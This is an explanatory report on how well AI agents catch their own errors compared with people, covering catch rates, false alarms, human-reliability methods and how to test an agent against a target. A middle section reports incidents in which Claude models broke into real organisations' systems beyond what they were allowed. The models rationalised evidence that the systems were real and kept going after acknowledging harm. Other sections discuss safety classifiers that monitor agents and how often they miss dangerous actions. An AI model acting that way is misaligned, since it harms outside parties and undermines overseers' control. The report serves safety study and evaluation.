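Of the 65 unsafe actions, 75 per cent were irreversible, so agents could have undone at most about 16. Some actions only look reversible. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) includes a test in which an agent must wait for a committee's approval before changing a system. An agent that doesn't wait can later reset the record of the change, but it has still acted without approval.

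These rates mean little without a false-alarm rate, because an agent that stopped before every command would never delete the wrong files. In *DMAIC-Bench*, agents took the right course in 90 per cent of the cases where they should have continued, or 75 per cent according to the experts. They therefore stopped needlessly in at most 10 or 25 per cent of those cases, but the sample included only 20 such cases.

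*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test of checks outside the agent, in which general monitoring rules flagged about 70 per cent of successful attacks on GPT-4o agents and 29 per cent of harmless runs. Suppose the same rates applied to an agent's own errors and 10 of every 1,000 runs were dangerous. The rules would flag 7 of those 10 and about 290 of the 990 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 42 would be genuine. Anyone who had to review every alarm might soon approve everything by habit.

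### When Claude models explained away the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Anthropic analysed three of the incidents in depth and was most concerned about the one involving Claude Mythos 5.

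In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether it could have recognised that they were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. The corresponding figures for an internal research model involved in another incident were 66 and 31 per cent.

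This looks a lot like fixation in a control room. The model started from a belief that its instructions supported, then explained away each contrary sign. A copy that had not been through the incident judged the same signs differently, as a colleague with a fresh view might. The copy had the same training and abilities, so the difference must come from what the original had already read and done.

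Anthropic found that the model's recent activity could also override an instruction. Researchers replayed the incident from points near the model's harmful actions and added a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

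An agent's error stops resembling fixation when its belief changes but its behaviour doesn't. A control room operator who accepts that a tank is leaking would normally stop treating the gauge as faulty. At one point in the incident, adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before.

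In other replays, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing after it had written that it might be causing real harm. The model stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent of these cases. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet always made it abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays. Anthropic therefore treats recklessness and biased reasoning as separate problems. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and its attempts to read the model's internal state were inconclusive.

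The internal research model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but by then it had already broken into outside systems. This may have been luck, since when Anthropic replayed the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the instructions gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, and it gave up within four turns every time after finding that its assigned target had gone offline. An agent may be more likely to stop when it detects a problem if it has an acceptable way to do so.

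In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The newer models' other 70 per cent of runs therefore don't show how often they would catch their own errors in real systems.

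### Which human errors have a counterpart in agents?

Agents make errors that resemble each of the human types, though the causes may differ:

| Human type | Example in an agent | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Typing an airport code into the address bar instead of the departure field | An agent has no feeling of movement to alert it, but can reread exactly what it entered |
| Lapse | Acting outside the task a few steps after a reminder of its limits | The reminder is still in the text the model receives, whereas a person may have forgotten it |
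| Rule-based mistake | Clearing the largest directory because the disk is full | Very similar to an administrator's mistake |
| Knowledge-based mistake | Concluding from mixed evidence that a real network is a replica | A copy of the model without the same history may reach the opposite conclusion |

In the first example, from Duan and colleagues, the agent was trying to search for a flight from Seattle but clicked the wrong box and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake at the next step, much as a person would on seeing the letters in the wrong place.

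The errors that derail agents seem to be mistakes more often than slips. Rahman and colleagues classify 46 per cent of first errors as errors of reasoning or planning. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the most common kind of error overall, but about two thirds of them followed from an earlier error. If agents find their own mistakes as hard to notice as people do, this could help explain why they so rarely notice their first error unaided. But none of these studies measured detection separately for slips, lapses and mistakes.

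Harmful actions that an agent chose knowingly do not belong in the table. They correspond to violations, like the administrator's decision to skip a backup because she is late. Counting them as uncaught errors would suggest that better warnings could prevent them, but Mythos 5 often went ahead after acknowledging the warning. *SEAM* (2026) tests for this with everyday hazards, such as an allergy that an agent can discover only by combining facts from two screens, and reports that agents recognise the harm and cause it anyway.

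It can be hard to tell whether a model made an error or knowingly broke a rule. During one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test covered it. If it believed this, it made a mistake about what it was allowed to do. Anthropic still calls the behaviour reckless because the model almost never questioned the assumption. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of what it knew, because models don't write down everything that influences their actions.

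### Can these rates be compared with human ones?

The study by Duan and colleagues is the closest to the human observation studies, because the errors were real and the researchers could count those that nobody noticed. Its 52 per cent is close to the share of errors that pilots noticed in the simulator sessions following Thomas and Petrilli's interviews, but flying and editing spreadsheets are too different for the similarity to mean much.

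Office work is a better match, and there people noticed 96.5 per cent of their errors. That figure is probably too high, and it can't be compared directly with the agents' 52 per cent, which counts errors corrected rather than noticed. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that these models were worse than office workers at catching errors in everyday computer tasks. It can't show how much worse they were, or whether the newest models still are.

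The rates from Rahman and colleagues need more caution because they cover only the first mistake in each run, and only mistakes that led away from a solution. Most human studies also include small errors that are easy to correct. For a fair comparison, people would have to do the same command-line tasks, with annotators marking their first mistakes by the same rule. The volunteers who ran the test auction site are the closest match, but their detection rate is too uncertain to show whether people or agents are better at catching their own errors.

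The planted-error results can't be compared with human detection rates, because the researchers chose the errors and, in some experiments, also chose tasks the model had already failed. People also behave oddly with planted errors. In Logan and Crump's experiments, for example, typists accepted inserted errors as their own.

Anthropic's replays start from selected moments in past incidents, so they can show what would have made a model stop at those moments but not how often models stop in ordinary work.

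## What catch rate should be asked of an agent that can run dangerous commands?

The catch rate an agent needs depends on how many commands it runs, how often it gets one wrong and how much loss its owner can accept. An agent that catches 90 per cent of its errors may be good enough to tidy a test server twice a week, but not to run a hospital's databases around the clock.

### Counting the errors that remain

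On average, the number of errors an agent leaves uncaught is:

uncaught errors = commands × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands a month and makes an error in one of every 1,000, which is ten errors a month. The NRC's SPAR-H method uses the same error rate as its starting value for a simple action by a plant operator, and a rate ten times as high for a diagnosis. Nobody has shown that either rate fits AI agents.

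Three of the human rates from earlier sections give very different results:

| Catch rate | Origin of the figure | Uncaught in 10,000 commands | Uncaught in 100,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | Average detection of skill-based errors | 1.4 | 14 |
| 60% | All errors detected and corrected, from SKYbrary's shares | 4 | 40 |
| 18% | Deviations that airline crews caught in 60 flights | 8.2 | 82 |

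None of the three figures is a true catch rate, because SKYbrary's have no time limit and the 18 per cent is for two pilots together.

If the agent runs ten times as many commands, it makes 100 errors a month. To leave only 1.4 of them uncaught, it would need to catch 98.6 per cent. It could also keep the 86 per cent catch rate and make a tenth as many errors per command.

A target for the catch rate alone can reward an agent for making and correcting trivial errors. If an agent makes ten serious errors and catches five, its catch rate is 50 per cent. If it also made 90 trivial typing errors and corrected them all, its catch rate would rise to 95 per cent, but five serious errors would still go uncaught. A limit on uncaught errors per 10,000 commands doesn't have this weakness.

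If errors are independent, an average of 1.4 uncaught errors a month gives about a 75 per cent chance of at least one in any month. To have a 90 per cent chance of a month with none, an owner would need a catch rate of about 99 per cent, even at the lower volume.

The limit should also depend on how much damage an error could do. Anthropic graded real Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0, for actions like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for harm like leaking a company's entire source code. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. One uncaught error a month might be a nuisance at 0 but ruinous at 10, so a single limit would be needlessly strict for minor errors or far too loose for severe ones.

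### When the damage is immediate

If a command does its damage at once, an administrator who notices the error from its outcome is too late. Her catch rate should include only errors she notices before she presses Enter, and researchers have rarely measured those separately. In button-pressing experiments, people stopped between 71 and 93 per cent of their wrong movements before completing them, but we can infer little from that about deleting a directory. The volunteers who ran the test auction site did a more relevant task, but the researchers recorded only the commands they ran.

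The statistics and database experiments allow a rough adjustment, because the researchers recorded how people noticed each error. A person who became suspicious usually did so because a result looked odd. Leaving out those cases keeps only sudden realisations and routine checks:

| Type of error | Noticed at all | Noticed without an odd result |
|---|---|---|
| Execution errors, statistics problems | 87% | 66% |
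| Solution method errors, statistics problems | 52% | 28% |
| Slips and lapses, database with varied complexity | 84% | 79% |
| Knowledge-based mistakes, database with varied complexity | 82% | 25% |

The adjustment barely changes the catch rate for slips in the database, but it cuts the catch rate for knowledge-based mistakes by more than two thirds. People would leave 7.5 out of ten such mistakes uncaught, instead of 1.8.

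Even the lower figures are probably too high, since people can suddenly realise an error, or find it in a check, long after making it. They may also be too low in one way, because an earlier, harmless command can produce an odd result too. For example, an administrator who lists a directory's files before deleting it may see something that makes her stop.

Safety engineers treat time in a similar way. In the SPAR-H table, an operator with too little time is certain to fail. With barely enough time, the operator has a 1 in 10 chance of getting a diagnosis wrong and a 1 in 100 chance of getting an action wrong. In normal conditions, those chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

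In a worked example from the NRC's course, an operator has to restore a plant's service water with just enough time, under high stress and in a complex situation. The analyst starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure and multiplies it by 10 for time, 2 for stress and 5 for complexity, which gives 1 in 10. An administrator who has just deleted a live database is in much the same position, except that she must first notice the error, while the operator already knows that something is wrong.

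The same adjustment removes most of the corrections researchers have observed in agents, because agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it. To count those corrections, an owner has to give the agent time to make them, for example by keeping deleted files recoverable for an hour.

### The cost of false alarms

A target for the catch rate also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose a check detects 86 per cent of errors and flags 1 per cent of harmless commands. In the month with 10,000 commands and ten errors, it would raise about nine real alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real.

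For half the alarms to be real, the check could flag no more than about 0.09 per cent of harmless commands.

Checking only dangerous commands produces fewer alarms but doesn't raise the share that are real. If 500 of the 10,000 commands are dangerous and they go wrong at the same rate as the rest, the check raises between five and six alarms a month instead of 109, and still only 8 per cent of them are real. That share rises only if the agent makes errors more often in dangerous commands than in others.

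Engineers at Anthropic measured this trade-off when they built auto mode, in which a separate model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. A fast first stage decides whether to flag an action, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged ones. They tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last column applies their rates to the month with ten errors:

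| Stage | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | About 1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | About 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a false alarm is and how much harm a miss could do. In Claude Code, a blocked agent is given the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. The user is involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An owner would have more reason to accept the extra misses if every alarm went to a person, and less reason if the agent could erase a production database.

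The 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

They do help in setting a target, because Claude had already tried to carry out these actions. The 83 per cent that the classifier stopped is therefore a catch rate for errors the agent had let through. The classifier missed the other 17 per cent. To leave 1.4 per cent of all errors uncaught with this classifier in place, the agent could let through about 8 per cent (0.014 ÷ 0.17), so it would have to catch about 92 per cent itself. Without the classifier, it would have to catch 98.6 per cent.

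### Testing an agent against a target

A good overall catch rate can hide a weakness in one type of error, so an owner needs to test each type separately. For example, a test that used only wrong directory names would not reveal errors in judging consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

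A test for slips might use two servers whose names differ by one digit. To test for lapses, the tester could ask for a backup at the start of a long task and then interrupt the agent with another request. A test for rule-based mistakes would use a full disk whose largest directory holds the only copy of an experiment. A test for knowledge-based mistakes might require the agent to work out that a monthly program needs files nobody has opened for weeks.

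Testers can also write an error directly into the agent's record of what it has done. This is quicker because every run contains an error, but models respond differently to planted errors than to their own. Setting a trap gives more realistic errors but takes more runs. If the agent falls into the trap one time in five, the tester needs 1,500 runs to observe 300 errors.

The tester also has to state each case's time to harm before the test begins, and count only the corrections the agent starts within that time.

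The tester then has to check that the correction worked. The NRC's course describes a radiotherapy technician who typed X, for a high-power X-ray beam, when she needed E, for a weaker electron beam. She noticed the slip and changed the letter before starting the treatment, which would count as a successful catch if a tester scored only what she typed. But the manufacturer had not anticipated a correction made that way, and the machine delivered the X-ray beam without the metal plate that limited its intensity. An error message then indicated that the patient had received no treatment, so she repeated it twice, and he died four months later.

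Once the cases are ready, the tester has to decide how many to run. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

The rule comes from the chance that an agent catches n errors in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if it misses a share p of its errors. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. To show that an agent misses no more than 1 per cent of its errors, a tester needs to see it catch about 300 in a row. The 1.4 per cent limit at the higher volume requires about 214.

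If the agent misses one error, the tester needs about 475 errors instead of 300 to support the same 1 per cent limit, and about 630 if it misses two. Even a good agent that misses only 1 error in 1,000 has a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one in 300 and so failing the shorter test.

These numbers assume independent trials, and running the same case 300 times does not make 300 independent trials. If a tester runs 30 cases ten times each and the agent never fails, the result is good evidence of how it handles those 30 cases. For new cases of the same kind, the safer limit on the failure rate is 3/30, or 10 per cent.

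Repeating each case is still useful, because a classifier that decides a case inconsistently can pass it on a single run. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, ran the same cases repeatedly through its own command classifier to look for inconsistent decisions. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four, the cause was usually vague instructions.

Testing an agent on four types of error, with a limit of 1 per cent on the miss rate for each, takes about 1,200 trials. If the agent catches every error, the limit on its overall miss rate is 3/1,200, or 0.25 per cent, as long as the test contains the same mix of errors as real work. Averaging the four separate limits would give 1 per cent, which is four times too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the caution built into each limit accumulates when people combine them.

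To show that the agent stops needlessly in no more than 1 per cent of harmless cases, the tester must run another 300 harmless cases without a false alarm. These should closely resemble the dangerous cases. Otherwise, an agent that stops whenever a command contains the word "delete" could pass.

### Matching the human rate

Anthropic based its decision to make auto mode the default on a test of whether it was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Professional testers blocked 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Each saw a single dangerous command, which the researchers had put in place of the text of an ordinary permission prompt.

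The argument for this standard is that the owner has to choose between the checks that are actually available. If people currently approve most dangerous commands, insisting on a 99 per cent catch rate before replacing them would keep the worse check in place. Many users had also stopped reviewing commands altogether. Sixty-two per cent had at some point switched off the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

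In the same comparison, people added little to what the classifier caught. It missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people had refused only six of those. The two checks together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. If people had refused the missed commands as often as the others, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed may also have been hard for people to recognise.

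But a human baseline can be very low. An agent could miss 95 per cent of the errors and still match the testers' rate late in a long session. The testers may also have been less careful than an administrator responsible for a live database, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk.

Engineers at Anthropic say the classifier, with its 17 per cent miss rate, is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every command carefully. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Matching the average user's catch rate is therefore a sensible minimum for replacing that user's review, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

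The testers also weren't checking their own work, whereas an agent that replaces an administrator takes over both the work and the job of catching errors in it. The fair comparison would be how many errors the agent and the administrator each leave uncaught in the same work, but nobody has measured that for administrators.

Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

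### Asking more of agents than of people

If an agent works faster than a person and many copies run at once, it can cause far more losses than a person even with the same catch rate, as in the example that required a catch rate of 98.6 per cent.

A higher volume of commands does not by itself justify asking for a higher catch rate. If an agent runs the same 10,000 commands in a day that an administrator runs in a month, and makes and catches errors at the same rates, it leaves the same number of errors uncaught for the same amount of work. If it does ten times as much work, the owner gets ten times the benefit along with ten times the losses. A company that accepted 1.4 small losses a month from one administrator might reasonably accept 14 from an agent doing the work of ten.

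The argument is much stronger for losses that do not scale this way. A company can lose its only customer database once, and no amount of extra work makes up for it. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake. Ten administrators are unlikely to misread the same instruction on the same night, but ten copies of an agent could, and each might then delete the backup needed to undo another's mistake.

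Speed also gives other people less time to help. If a server keeps deleted files for 30 minutes, an administrator might run 20 more commands in that time, while an agent might run 2,000, many of them relying on the files being gone. A colleague who notices the error after 20 minutes would have much more to undo if the agent had made it.

Process engineers already set requirements according to the size of the risk, and don't lower them to match the average operator's performance. *Guidance on Quantified Human Reliability Analysis (QHRA)* quotes an international standard that lets a hazardous plant claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces a risk by up to a factor of ten, provided the plant shows that the operator has enough time and training. To claim a larger reduction, the plant must meet the standard's stricter requirements for the whole system, including sensors and equipment.

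A factor of ten means catching 90 per cent of the dangerous events. By that rule, an agent that needs a catch rate of 98.6 per cent would need more than one attentive reviewer, and probably technical barriers too, such as a tool that blocks deletion of the last copy of anything.

Asking more of agents is therefore justified where the total loss matters more than the loss per task. Fewer errors, slower deletion and better backups also reduce that total, so the extra safety does not all have to come from the agent's catch rate.

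### Objections to any single human rate

Some safety researchers reject error counts as a measure of safety. If they are right, there is no human rate for an agent to match or exceed. The best-known version of the argument, a joke that uses real figures, is in Dekker's *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (2007). Dekker divides the estimated deaths from medical error in the United States by the number of doctors, and accidental gun deaths by the number of gun owners. By this measure, a doctor is about 7,500 times as likely as a gun owner to kill somebody by mistake.

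The comparison between doctors and guns is absurd because doctors treat sick people all day, while most guns sit unused. It divides by the wrong number. Counting errors per treatment, or per command for an agent, would remove much of the absurdity, and the formula for uncaught errors already counts them that way.

Dekker's other evidence, a study by Hollnagel and Amalberti, is harder to dismiss. Pairs of psychologists and air traffic controllers watched the same controllers at work and recorded errors using the same method. The two groups of observers recorded different numbers and kinds of error, and very few errors appeared on both lists. The controllers doing the work said some of these "errors" were deliberate ways of handling problems they had foreseen. Observers can't agree on the share of errors people catch if they don't agree on what counts as an error.

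Woods and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that calling something a human error is a social and psychological judgement.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) add in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that comparisons between people and machines have always used technological standards, which rarely favour people. A person measured as a component looks slow and unreliable, but the variability behind that apparent unreliability also lets people cope when the work differs from what the designers imagined. In a study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to relabel channels and rearrange the screen on a new monitor before each heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

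An observer with the manual might count this as a deviation. An agent that left the monitor in its original state would avoid this "error", and its catch rate could look better than the team's even though the patient was less safe. The same could happen on a server if an agent perfectly followed an outdated procedure that an experienced administrator would have known to ignore.

Catch rates for agents also vary with context. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of dangerous actions in deliberately varied maintenance tasks, compared with the 17 per cent that Anthropic measured. For people, *Guidance on Quantified Human Reliability Analysis (QHRA)* gives the example of a simple task that fails once in 10,000 attempts in ideal laboratory conditions, but once in ten under stress or distraction. That thousandfold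 range is far wider than the difference between any two targets an owner is likely to consider.

These objections rule out holding every agent to one human rate, such as 86 per cent, on every task. They are weaker against a narrowly defined count of losses. Observers will rarely disagree about whether the only copy of a database still exists, even if they may disagree about whether an administrator was wrong to skip a step. An owner can avoid much of the dispute by defining the loss before the test and counting it in the system where the agent will work.

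Dekker proposes instead to study how people create safety in their daily work and whether an organisation questions its own ideas about risk. He concedes that people can debate whether these processes are any more real than errors. Cooper (2020) criticises Safety-II, an approach within the same wider movement, in *The Emperor has no clothes*. An owner deciding whether an agent may delete files can study the organisation to learn which errors to test for, but this does not supply a limit.

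Part of the argument does apply to agents. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, concludes that researchers need to look beyond individual errors to failures of whole systems. An agent that caught 99 per cent of its errors would still have faced GitLab's broken backups the first time it missed one.
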